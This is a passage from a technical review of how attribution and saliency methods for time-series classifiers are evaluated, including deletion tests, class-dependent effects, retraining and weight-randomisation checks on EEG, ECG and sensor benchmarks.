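Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Saliency Map*, applied learned masks to three convolutional networks that recognise emotions from EEG. The recordings came from 32 people who each watched 40 video clips and rated how they felt. The networks were EEGNet (1,210 weights), TSception (12,563) and DeepConvNet (281,427), the type Schirrmeister and colleagues used for movements.

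The replacement combines a temporal average over 15 samples, c₁, with a spatial average over 28 electrodes, c₂:

r = (e^c₁ · c₁ + e^c₂ · c₂) / (e^c₁ + e^c₂).

The formula gives more weight to the more positive average, when it should favour the more informative one. If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is −1, the replacement is 0.76. Turning the signal upside down swaps these two values, but the replacement is still 0.76 instead of −0.76. The replacement is never below the ordinary mean of the two averages, so masking tends to shift the signal upwards. The spatial average also covers 28 of the 32 electrodes, so it is closer to an average of the whole scalp than to a local one.

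To test the masks, Wang and colleagues averaged them over time, set the six highest-scored electrodes to zero and measured the networks' accuracy. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the six lowest-scored electrodes or chose the electrodes by plain gradient saliency. The advantage over gradients grew with network size. Removing the 64 highest-scored time steps gave a similar result. The masks were less effective at finding important electrodes when the search used zeros instead of averages of the surrounding signal.

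The comparison doesn't show that masks are better than gradient methods in general. Wang and colleagues object that a linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so it can't explain an individual recording. This is true of plain gradients, but not of gradient times input or integrated gradients, which they didn't test. Their own method is also close to these two. They derive that the gradient of the loss with respect to a mask value equals the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered sample, multiplied by the difference between the original sample and its replacement. This product is gradient times input with the surrounding signal as the reference.

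In most of the experiments, the loss had no term for the size of the mask, so a mask of all ones would have satisfied it perfectly. Nothing pushed unused samples towards 0, which makes a single mask value hard to interpret. Adding a size term similar to Dynamask's first suppressed the electrodes at the top of the list. The term sorts the mask values, and because these were all equal at the start, sorting only reproduced the order of the electrodes. Running the first 100 steps without the size term solved this. The resulting maps were easier to read but worse at identifying important electrodes.

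### Evidence for and against

A mask value shows how much of a sample to keep, but not whether the sample raised or lowered the output, a limitation Enguehard acknowledges. *TIMING* argues that common ways of scoring attributions also hide contributions of opposite sign, and reports that integrated gradients does well when scored with cumulative measures instead.

Take a network whose score for a class is

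f = 1 + 3x₁ − 3x₂,

with both inputs equal to 1. The score is 1, with strong evidence on both sides. Integrated gradients from zero gives +3 and −3. Setting both inputs to zero at once leaves the score at 1, so a test that removes the two together concludes that they don't matter. The smallest preservation mask is empty for the same reason. A cumulative measure removes one input at a time and adds up the absolute changes. The score goes from 1 to −2 and back to 1, which gives a total of 6.

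The argument is correct for this example, and the problem is plausible for real recordings, such as an ECG with normal P waves but an irregular rhythm. But cancellation only occurs because the test ignores the signs of the scores and removes both inputs together. A simpler solution is to remove only the inputs with positive scores, which lowers f from 1 to −2 and shows that the first input supported the class.

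The good performance of integrated gradients on such a measure is also unsurprising. If a network adds up separate contributions from each input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives exactly the change in output from setting each input to zero. Ranking the inputs by the size of these changes then produces the highest possible cumulative total for any number of removed inputs. A good result may therefore mean only that the network is nearly additive.

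The step detector is not additive, and it shows a weakness of cumulative measures. The table gives the detector's output as two samples are replaced one after the other, with the cumulative total in brackets.

| Samples, in order | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the background value |
|---|---|---|
| 7, then 4 (the two bumps) | 4, 3, 2 (total 1 + 1 = 2) | 4, 3, 0 (total 1 + 3 = 4) |
| 7, then 6 (order from integrated gradients) | 4, 3, 3 (total 1 + 0 = 1) | 4, 3, 3 (total 1 + 0 = 1) |
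| 6, then 7 | 4, 6, 3 (total 2 + 3 = 5) | 4, 4, 3 (total 0 + 1 = 1) |

When the replacement value is zero, a ranking that starts with sample 6, which is flat background, has the highest total. Setting sample 6 to zero creates a larger step, and removing the second bump then eliminates that step. The cumulative measure counts both changes, although the first replacement caused them. With the background value as the replacement, the ranking of the two bumps correctly has the highest total.

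When the cumulative total is much larger than the overall change, the signal may contain conflicting evidence, or the replacements may have created evidence of their own. Repeating the test with another replacement value helps to distinguish these cases. In the two-input example, replacing the inputs with 0.5 instead of zero halves the total to 3, but all of that total still comes from changes that cancel. In the step detector, using the background value reduces the total for samples 6 and 7 from 5 to 1, and no changes cancel any more.

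## Deletion tests on public benchmark series

Most comparisons of attribution methods on real recordings rely on deletion tests, because these recordings have no planted signal to check the attributions against. Deletion tests are easy to run on public data, but their results depend on the replacement value, the network and the recording's class.

### Curves, areas and errors

To draw a deletion curve, an investigator replaces samples in order of attribution score, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. An insertion curve starts from a fully replaced recording and restores the samples in the same order. A good attribution should give a deletion curve that falls quickly, with a small area under it, and an insertion curve that rises quickly, with a large area under it.

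Take a recording of class A with four segments:

| Segments replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first row is the deletion curve. The second row, read from right to left, is the insertion curve, because restoring the two highest-scored segments gives the same signal as removing the two lowest-scored. Over the four steps, the first row averages 0.30 and the second averages 0.625. The difference, 0.325, is the degradation score. It is zero if the order of removal has no effect, and negative if the low-scored segments matter more.

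Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the effect of a random change I to the signal:

E[(Σₜ Iₜ · Rₜ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where Rₜ is the score of sample t. In the step detector, with its signal (2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 6, 2), the gradient at sample 7 is 1. Lowering that sample by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5, exactly as the gradient predicts, so the error is 0. Lowering it by 4, to the background value, lowers the output by only 1, while the gradient predicts 4, so the squared error is 9. Infidelity therefore favours gradients if the changes are small.

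Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the investigator adds slight noise to the signal. Lower values count as better, although a map that was identical for every recording would get a perfect score of 0.

### Twelve methods on six data sets

In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) compared twelve attribution methods on a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained it on six public data sets, including FordA (single-channel sensor recordings of 500 samples), ECG5000 (single heartbeats) and FaceDetection (144 channels), and computed attribution maps for 100 test recordings from each.

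The insertion test started with zeros and restored samples until 90% of the recordings regained their original prediction. The table shows the percentage of samples this required on two data sets, along with infidelity and sensitivity. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Samples needed, FordA | Samples needed, ECG5000 | Infidelity, ECG5000 | Sensitivity, FordA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 88% | 32% | 0.817 | 0.08 |
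| Gradient times input | 69% | 18% | 0.814 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 11% | 0.826 | 0.09 |
| GradientSHAP | 69% | 15% | 0.790 | 1.04 |
| Guided backpropagation | 33% | 13% | 0.806 | 0.04 |
| Feature ablation | 44% | 6% | 0.846 | 0.05 |
| Feature permutation | 44% | 6% | 0.795 | 0.05 |
| Occlusion | 43% | 9% | 0.811 | 0.03 |
| Dynamask | 50% | 18% | 0.827 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 79% | 8% | 0.804 | 0.70 |
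| Kernel SHAP | 90% | 8% | 0.829 | 0.89 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 65% | 10% | 0.815 | 0.55 |

Mercier and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods do better on the occlusion test and sensitivity, while gradient methods do better on runtime and infidelity. The runtime result is the clearest, since methods that replace values one at a time became impractically slow on FaceDetection, which has 8,928 values per recording.

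The infidelity result is unreliable. Feature ablation and feature permutation had identical results in the insertion test and identical sensitivity on all six data sets, so they almost certainly produced the same maps. Yet on ECG5000, feature permutation had the second-best infidelity of the twelve methods and feature ablation had the worst. Mercier and colleagues estimated infidelity from 100 random changes per recording, and chance alone evidently shifts the estimate by as much as the methods differ. They are more cautious in the text than in the abstract, describing the gradient methods as only slightly better.

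The infidelity scores are also suspiciously close, since some of the maps were very different from each other. A map of zeros predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. If the real maps also predict changes much smaller than the true ones, they will all score about the same as the map of zeros, and their scores will depend more on the network than on the attribution.

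Sensitivity separates the methods better, but part of the difference comes only from random sampling. GradientSHAP, LIME, Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values all draw random samples, so their maps differ between runs even if the signal stays the same. Drawing more samples would lower their sensitivity. Mercier and colleagues attribute Dynamask's perfect score to its nearly binary masks, and point out that these masks also make it bad at ranking the samples in a signal.

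In the insertion test, whether the perturbation methods did better than the gradient methods depended on the dataset. On UWaveGestureLibraryAll, a set of hand-gesture recordings, feature ablation needed 26% of the samples to restore the prediction and occlusion needed 33%, while four of the five gradient methods needed only 11% or 12%. Guided backpropagation, the best method on FordA, failed a different check. When Mercier and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a trained network, its maps stayed close to the originals, while the correlation for the other methods dropped by at least 0.5. Guided backpropagation can therefore find samples that restore the prediction even though its maps reflect little of what the upper layers learned.

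### Sixteen ways to replace a sample

Gradient saliency and Kernel SHAP were the two worst methods on FordA in that insertion test. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, used a different network and replacement value on the same data set and found that these two methods did best.

Schlegel and Keim tested seven methods on small networks with three convolutional layers, using 16 replacement rules. Nine rules replaced single samples, and seven replaced windows a tenth as long as the recording. The replacement values included zeros, means, extremes of the data set, random values, and values far below or above anything in the data. For each recording, they replaced the top 1% of samples, then the top 2%, continuing in 1% steps until the predicted class changed or they reached 75%. They then counted the recordings whose predicted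 class had changed.

| Data set and replacement | Saliency | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (3,601 recordings), zeros | 1,744 | 1,746 | 1,743 | **2,029** | 1,743 |
| FordA, windows far below the data | **2,088** | 1,768 | 1,804 | 1,639 | 2,049 |
| FordB (3,636 recordings), windows of zeros | 3,425 | 2,903 | 2,558 | 1,557 | **3,472** |
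| FordB, windows far above the data | 1,904 | 1,039 | 1,009 | 461 | **1,919** |
| ElectricDevices (8,926 recordings), zeros | 7,227 | 8,566 | **8,782** | 5,249 | 7,944 |
| ElectricDevices, the data set's maximum | 8,627 | 8,844 | 8,884 | 5,606 | **8,906** |

Schlegel and Keim conclude that one replacement rule isn't enough to choose an attribution method, and the table supports this. They also recommend Kernel SHAP for quality and saliency for speed, but this is less convincing because the count treats a recording that flips after 1% of its samples change the same as one that flips after 75%. They do plot the number of changed samples, and find that many FordB recordings flip only after a large part of the signal is replaced.

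The 16 rules also overlap. The recordings have a mean of zero, so replacing samples with zero gives the same result as replacing them with the recording's own mean. A majority of rules favouring one method can therefore include the same evidence twice.

On FordA, between 1,743 and 1,746 recordings flipped under each of the nine single-sample rules and each of the six methods other than occlusion. The smaller of FordA's two classes makes up 48.7% of the training set, or about 1,750 recordings. On FordB, most of the corresponding counts are 1,777, and the smaller class has about 1,770 recordings. The simplest explanation is that these networks assigned almost any heavily altered recording to the larger class. Recordings from the smaller class would then flip regardless of which samples the method chose, and recordings from the larger class would not flip.

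Schlegel and Keim suspected something similar from their FordB plots. They suggest that the network learned a narrow range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other. If so, its deletion counts would be of almost no use for judging the attribution methods.

### Judging removal by removal

A deletion test repeats much of the calculation that occlusion uses to produce its scores. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that such tests favour attribution methods whose calculations resemble the test.

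If occlusion and the deletion test use the same replacement value and remove one sample at a time, the sample that occlusion ranks first will, by definition, lower the output at least as much as any other. This isn't guaranteed for later removals. In the step detector, occlusion gives the first bump a score of 0, so the ranking provides no reason to remove that bump after sample 7.

The shape of the removed part can also favour some methods over others. Löffler and colleagues describe two variants of the test. One removes the highest-scored samples wherever they are and averages the output over the steps. The other replaces a whole window around the highest-scored sample with mean values and measures a single drop. The second variant suits methods that highlight continuous stretches, but it can misrepresent a network that relies on several short, separate events.

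Methods that use random masks have the same problem. TimeREISE, which Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed proposed in 2022, adapts the RISE estimator to time series by drawing masks with several densities and levels of coarseness. It computes its scores by averaging the network's output over signals with missing parts, so a deletion or insertion test partly repeats the same measurement.

This advantage is limited in the published results. On FordB and ElectricDevices, occlusion flipped the fewest recordings of the seven methods under all 16 rules that Schlegel and Keim used. This may be because they replaced only samples whose scores exceeded a threshold. If a network is so confident that removing a single sample doesn't measurably change its output, many occlusion scores are exactly zero, and samples tied at the threshold stay in the recording.

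A deletion test of occlusion is still worth running because it can reveal redundancy and interactions between samples, but it can't show that occlusion is better than a gradient method in general. A fairer comparison would compute the occlusion scores with one replacement value and test them with another, although the scores and the test would both still define importance by removal.

### One class responds and the other doesn't

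An average over all recordings can hide the fact that a test works for only half of them. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in four public data sets in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven.

They trained two convolutional networks on each data set, a ResNet and an InceptionTime. Test accuracy was 94% to 95% on FordA, 80% to 85% on FordB, above 99% on Wafer and about 70% on ElectricDevices. They took 300 test recordings from each class and computed attributions with plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They then replaced samples in steps of 2% of the recording's length, up to 50%, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up, and computed the degradation score.

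The replacements were zeros, the mean of the preceding tenth of the recording, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the sample with its sign flipped, and the recording's maximum minus the sample. Zeros and local means usually gave the highest average scores over both classes. Occlusion, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP usually did best, and plain gradients often did no better than a random order.

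The averages looked quite different once Baer and colleagues separated the classes. On FordB, class 1 had high degradation scores with the better methods, while the scores for class 0 clustered tightly around zero under every replacement. To measure this, they subtracted a penalty from the mean score, equal to half the difference between the two classes. If the classes are equally large and have mean scores a and b, the adjusted score is

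(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2,

which is simply the lower of a and b. The published values therefore reveal both class scores. The table shows them for InceptionTime with zeros as the replacement.

| Data set | Method | Mean of both classes | Lower class score | Higher class score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Plain gradients | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| FordA | Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
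| FordA | Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | Plain gradients | −0.072 | −0.159 | 0.015 |
| FordB | Integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.169 |
| FordB | Occlusion | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | Plain gradients | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Wafer | Integrated gradients | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.149 |
| Wafer | Occlusion | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

For occlusion on FordA, the mean of 0.205 combines two classes with very different results. One class, half of the recordings, averaged 0.41, while the order of removal made no difference for the other. The bad average for plain gradients also comes from only one class.

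A benchmark's result therefore depends on how common each class is. For occlusion on FordA, the two class scores would average 0.37 if 90% of the recordings came from the class that responds and 0.04 if only 10% did, even with the same network and maps. Baer and colleagues avoided this by sampling the classes equally, but 89% of Wafer's own test set belongs to one class.

They also report that replacements with the highest average scores tended to have the largest class differences. This is almost certain to happen if one class barely responds to any replacement, because a high average then has to come from the other class.

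Changing the replacement can also reverse the ranking of methods. For InceptionTime on Wafer, occlusion had the highest mean of the five methods with zeros (0.278) and the lowest with Gaussian noise (−0.204). GradientSHAP rose from 0.050 with zeros to 0.177 with noise, where it ranked first. A test that favours matching replacements would be expected to give this result if the software computed occlusion by inserting zeros, as many programs do by default.

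### What the network makes of a flat line

Baer and colleagues suggest that the network associates certain replacement values with one class, which would affect the scores. In the example with four segments, replacing all four leaves a flat line with a probability of 0.2 for class A. If there are only two classes, the same line has a probability of 0.8 for class B. A recording of class B that starts at 0.9 would therefore fall only to 0.8, even if the attribution found exactly the right samples.

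Deletion tests could easily give different scores for two classes when a network recognises one by a pattern and the other by the absence of that pattern. Removing samples can destroy evidence of a fault, but it can't create a fault in a healthy recording. The degradation score for healthy recordings would therefore be near zero, and this wouldn't be evidence against the attribution method.

In the comparison by Mercier and colleagues, the results on the Anomaly data set may be an extreme case. All twelve methods, including Kernel SHAP and saliency, which did badly elsewhere, needed only 1% of the samples to restore 90% of the predictions. Mercier and colleagues take this to mean that highlighting very few samples is enough. But if the network classifies a line of zeros as normal, and most series are normal, then most predictions are already correct before the test restores any samples.

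Baer and colleagues also tried replacing samples with constants from −2 to 2. On FordA and FordB, a value of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, but they were still low. For occlusion on FordB with InceptionTime, the lower of the two class scores rose from 0.015 with zeros to 0.039. Many negative constants made the scores worse. With −1.5 on FordA, the lower class score for integrated gradients was −0.100, so for that class, removing the samples with the lowest attributions did more damage than removing those with the highest.

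The explanation is still a hypothesis, because these results don't include the network's output for a flat recording. Running the network on a flat recording at each constant value would take a few seconds and show which class it favours. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting scores for each class separately and using several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. For a healthy recording, the replacement might need to be a segment from a faulty one, much as CausalConceptTS replaces parts of a heartbeat with generated segments from a chosen class.

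### Known patterns and opposite verdicts

A low degradation score could still mean that the attributions for that class really are worse. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer and colleagues tested this on artificial data. Each series has 150 samples of Gaussian noise and one pattern at a random position. The pattern is a raised level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four data sets, the pattern has a height of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, it lasts 30 samples in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

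The study again used ResNet and InceptionTime, with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. All networks were at least 90% accurate, except that InceptionTime was 72% accurate on pulses of different heights. The study scored each map in two ways. The first was the area under the precision–recall curve for the pattern's true location, rescaled so that a random map scores 0. The second was the degradation score, for which the study replaced samples with zeros or noise. The number of samples replaced equalled the number in the pattern.

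Attributions were better for class 1, which had the higher or longer pattern, in seven of the eight data sets when scored against the true location, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when scored by degradation. For example, with occlusion on the ResNet and sine waves of different heights, the location score was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1, while the degradation score with zeros was 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. The average rank correlation between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class.

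So the two tests can't both be measuring the same quality. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* concludes that removal scores are a doubtful substitute for knowing where the pattern is. But as with the planted boxes, the location score is not a reliable guide to what the network uses either. The paper acknowledges that a network may use only the edges of a raised level, where the signal jumps. Consistent with this, both scores were low for raised levels.

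Standardising the signals also spreads information beyond the pattern. Rescaling each series separately to a standard deviation of 1 makes the surrounding noise smaller when the pattern is higher. When the raised level lasts 60 of the 150 samples, the noise outside it has a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A classifier that measured only the size of this background noise would be right more than 90% of the time. An attribution that marked the background could therefore be faithful, yet the location score would count it as an error.

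The study also shows that guessing how a network will respond to a replacement is risky. In most of the data sets, class 0 responded more than the other class. One would expect it not to respond, because erasing a low pattern makes a series look even less like one with a high pattern. But every training series contained a pattern, so training didn't determine what the networks should do without one.

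### Retraining on the altered signals

A network's response to gaps would be less arbitrary if it had seen gaps in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An investigator computes attributions for all training and test inputs, then replaces the same share of each input, choosing the highest-scored parts. The investigator trains a new network on the altered data and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal.

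If accuracy stays low after retraining, the removed parts contained information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues found that, on photographs, several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than random removal. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did better.

The obvious objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network, while the attributions explain the original one. Suppose a signal has two identical channels and the original network uses only the first. A perfect attribution marks the first channel. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't change, so the perfect attribution looks worthless. The leads of an ECG are similarly redundant.

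The positions of the gaps can also reveal the class. If the maps highlight the start of every recording in class A and the end of every recording in class B, the new network can classify every recording correctly from the position of the gap alone. ROAR therefore measures how much class information the altered data set still contains, and some of that information may come from the attribution method.

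Turbé and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification*, made a smaller change by including perturbed signals in the original training, so that the altered signals in the deletion test would be less unfamiliar. The same network is used to produce the attributions and to run the deletion test, which avoids the main objection to ROAR. According to Baer and colleagues, later work extended this approach to multichannel signals, replaced whole chunks of the signal and averaged the results over several replacement rules.

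A network trained with random gaps differs from the one that ordinary training would have produced. If two channels are identical, ordinary training may leave the network dependent on one of them, whereas training with random gaps favors using both. A deletion test on the network trained with gaps is valid for that network, but an investigator can't assume that the result also explains an existing medical device. Training with random gaps also doesn't prepare a network for every pattern of removal, such as a gap in the same place in every heartbeat.

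The approach could reduce the class effect, because the network trains on gaps in recordings of both classes and learns that a gap by itself is not evidence for either. It can't remove the effect completely, because the network must still assign some probability to each class when nothing is left of a recording.

### A good score without looking at the classifier

Newer papers still use deletion tests to support their explanations. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptTime, a non-convolutional classifier meant to be interpretable by design. A forecasting model predicts each sample from the earlier ones, and the method divides the recording where the prediction is poor. It describes each piece by statistics of the forecast and compares it with typical pieces, called prototypes. A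 small transformer then predicts the class from these comparisons.

ConceptTime ranks the pieces by how close they are to their nearest prototype. Abeywickrama and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pieces first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. On a data set of epileptic seizures, ConceptTime had the lowest area of the methods compared, 0.804. On a data set of six human activities, GradientSHAP was slightly better, with 0.411 against 0.418. TimeX and TimeX++ did no better than random deletion. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of explaining such a classifier by perturbing its input.

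However, the ranking can't show what the classifier relies on, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. The prototypes come from clustering without class labels, and the distances would be the same if the transformer's weights were random. Pieces close to a prototype may be the easiest to assign to one, and so carry the clearest information for any classifier that uses the assignments. This explains how the ranking can do well in a deletion test even though it would fail a weight randomisation test of the transformer.

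The area of 0.804 may also reflect the class effect. The seizure data originally had five classes, and Abeywickrama and colleagues merged the four without seizures into one. If the five were equally common, a classifier that always predicted "no seizure" would be 80% accurate. Accuracy would then fall only to about 0.8 if deletion made the classifier label every recording "no seizure", but to 0.2 if it made every label "seizure". Separate curves for recordings with and without seizures would show whether the deleted pieces mattered to both classes or only to one.

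## Ninety ECG networks: do attribution maps repeat and depend on training?

Many published attribution maps come from a single trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data produces a different network and perhaps a different map. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses and compared their maps from twelve attribution methods. They also checked whether the maps depend on the trained weights, and whether altering the highest-scored samples harms the diagnosis.

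### One beat per recording

The data were 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Each network received eight leads of the median beat, a representative heartbeat that software computes by aligning all the beats in a ten-second recording. Arends and colleagues chose the median beat to keep differences between beats out of the maps. Each network had 22 one-dimensional convolutional layers with filters seven samples long, and gave a yes-or-no answer for one diagnosis. The mean ROC–AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

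A median beat doesn't preserve the irregular timing that is one of the two main signs of atrial fibrillation. It probably also loses much of the fibrillatory waves, because they don't line up with the QRS complexes. The atrial fibrillation networks therefore had to rely mostly on the shape of one beat, including the missing P wave, so their maps can't show how a network uses rhythm in a full recording.

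Eleven of the twelve methods use gradients or activations. Only Shapley sampling works by perturbing the input.

### Agreement between methods

Arends and colleagues smoothed the maps and computed the correlation between each pair of methods' maps for the same network and ECG. Correlations between different families of methods were all low. Among the methods that compare the input with a reference, correlations ranged from 0.34, for a pair involving DeepLiftSHAP, to 0.96, for two closely related methods, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

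Two methods can use the same gradients and still produce uncorrelated maps, so the low correlations don't show that any method is wrong. For example, if four samples all have a value of 1 and their gradients are +1, −1, +2 and −2, gradient times input gives those same four numbers, while saliency with absolute values gives 1, 1, 2 and 2. The correlation between the two maps is 0, although neither contains an error. Arends and colleagues therefore treat this experiment as a description of how the methods relate, not as a test of which is right.

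### Ten runs, ten networks

The repeatability test compared maps from the same method on the same ECG across networks trained for the same diagnosis from different starting weights. The mean correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, had the lowest at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest at 0.82. Averaged over the methods, the correlation varied little between diagnoses, from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy to 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay between the activation of the atria and the ventricles.

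Arends and colleagues see these values as a failure of the methods, citing implementation invariance, the principle that functionally equivalent networks should get the same attributions. But networks are functionally equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible input, and ten networks with similar accuracy may not. Suppose one network bases a diagnosis only on lead V1 and another only on V2. If the disease changes both leads, the networks can give the same diagnosis for every patient, but a faithful map would assign all the attribution to V1 for the first network and to V2 for the second. With one score for each of the eight leads, the correlation between these two correct maps is −0.14.

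Arends and colleagues acknowledge that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid solutions. They were still surprised that the correlation was only 0.57 for sinus rhythm, the normal rhythm, because they expected such a simple task to have few relevant segments. But an easy task may have more relevant segments, since a network can detect a normal P wave in any of several leads.

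An investigator can separate the two explanations by varying the randomness in the network and in the attribution method independently. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this with recurrent networks trained on data from online courses. Five networks per course had indistinguishable accuracy, but their importance scores varied widely. The scores varied much less when the network stayed the same and only the attribution method's random seed changed. The disagreement there came mostly from the networks, or at least from how the method responded to real differences between them. The ECG comparison has no equivalent control. Several of its methods draw random samples, although Arends and colleagues increased settings such as the number of samples until the maps stopped changing visibly.

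Whatever makes the maps differ, a map from one network is weak evidence about a disease. If the maps of ten equally accurate networks highlight different parts of the heartbeat, an investigator who trained only one could easily mistake that network's solution for a property of the heart. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, which compared methods on brain scans, also used ten training runs per data set but by default analysed only the network with the lowest validation loss. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it hides how much the maps would vary between runs.

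### Why a steady map can be uninformative

A method that marked the QRS complex in every ECG, regardless of the network, would produce maps with a correlation of 1 across training runs, but they would contain no information about any of the networks. Repeatability is therefore evidence for a method only if its maps also change when the network does.

SmoothGrad's score of 0.82 may come partly from averaging. Suppose each gradient map is the sum of a pattern that all ten networks share and a rough component specific to each network, with equal variance. Two such maps have a correlation of 0.5. If averaging over noisy copies of the ECG reduces the variance of the rough component to a quarter, the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, even though the networks are no more alike. Whether the averaged map is a better explanation depends on whether the rough component was noise or a real difference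 between the networks.

The weight randomisation test is meant to detect maps that don't depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for images in two versions. The cascading version randomises the layers' weights cumulatively, from the last layer to the first. The independent version randomises only one layer at a time.

Adebayo and colleagues motivated the test with an edge detector, a simple image filter that has no training. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps and often marks the object that a person would expect the network to use. For an ECG, the equivalent could be the absolute difference between neighbouring samples. This difference is largest at the QRS complex, which a network could plausibly use for many diagnoses.

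On images, plain gradients passed the test and guided backpropagation failed it. Arends and colleagues ran the cascading version on one network for atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original map fell for every method within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's ROC–AUC. The correlation approached zero for most methods, but for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when all the weights were random.

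### What survives randomisation

Arends and colleagues conclude that these three methods don't fully depend on what the network has learned. Taking absolute values of the scores may also have contributed to the correlations they found, since that alone can keep a correlation above zero. They used Captum, a software library whose saliency function returns absolute gradients by default.

A linear network's output is the sum of each sample times its weight. If one sample in ten is ten times as large as the others, like a QRS complex, and the investigator replaces normally distributed weights with new ones, the correlation between the old and new maps from gradient times input is zero on average. With absolute values, it is 0.54, because both maps are large at the QRS complex whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern on images. For integrated gradients and gradient times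 input, the rank correlation stayed high with absolute values but dropped to zero almost immediately with signed ones.

Saliency uses the gradient without multiplying it by the signal, so the example can't fully explain the saliency result. But a convolutional network with random weights still responds to steep changes in the signal, and its gradients depend on which ReLUs these responses activate. Adebayo and colleagues show that, for a network with one convolutional layer followed by a sum, the gradient map mostly marks edges.

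A correlation of zero doesn't prove that a map is good either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that pure noise gets nearly the best possible result, because two unrelated noise maps are uncorrelated. A method with noisy maps can therefore look more dependent on the network than a method with smooth ones. Randomising the weights may also add noise to the maps, because it may make the network's function less smooth (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021).

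Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little after randomisation. Skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, so randomising one layer in a network that has them can leave the class scores almost as they were, and the map should then hardly change. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to dominate the output even after the layers above them are randomised. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, the three methods in the ECG test do depend on the weights, since their correlations fell too. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

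Researchers have proposed several fixes for the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents one version that averages over noise and another that does not measure how similar two maps are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) compares trained networks with each other, using images that contain two objects. One network learns to classify the first object and another the second, so faithful maps of the same image should highlight different objects. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed this version.

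The ninety ECG networks would suit this last approach because they all trained on the same ECGs with different labels. On a given ECG, a network for atrial fibrillation and one for left bundle branch block, which changes the QRS complex, should have different maps. If SmoothGrad's maps for two such networks also had a correlation of 0.8, the similarity of its maps across training runs would mostly reflect the ECG. If the correlation were close to zero, the 0.82 across training runs would be good evidence that networks trained for the same diagnosis learn similar things.

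### Perturbing the highest-scored points

The fourth experiment adapts a deletion test called remove and debias (ROAD), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) designed for images in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They wanted to avoid filling deleted pixels with a fixed value, because this makes the gaps easy to recognise and their shape can reveal the class. On small photographs, a network given only the masks showing which pixels were deleted reached almost 80% accuracy with one attribution method, compared with 85% for the full images.

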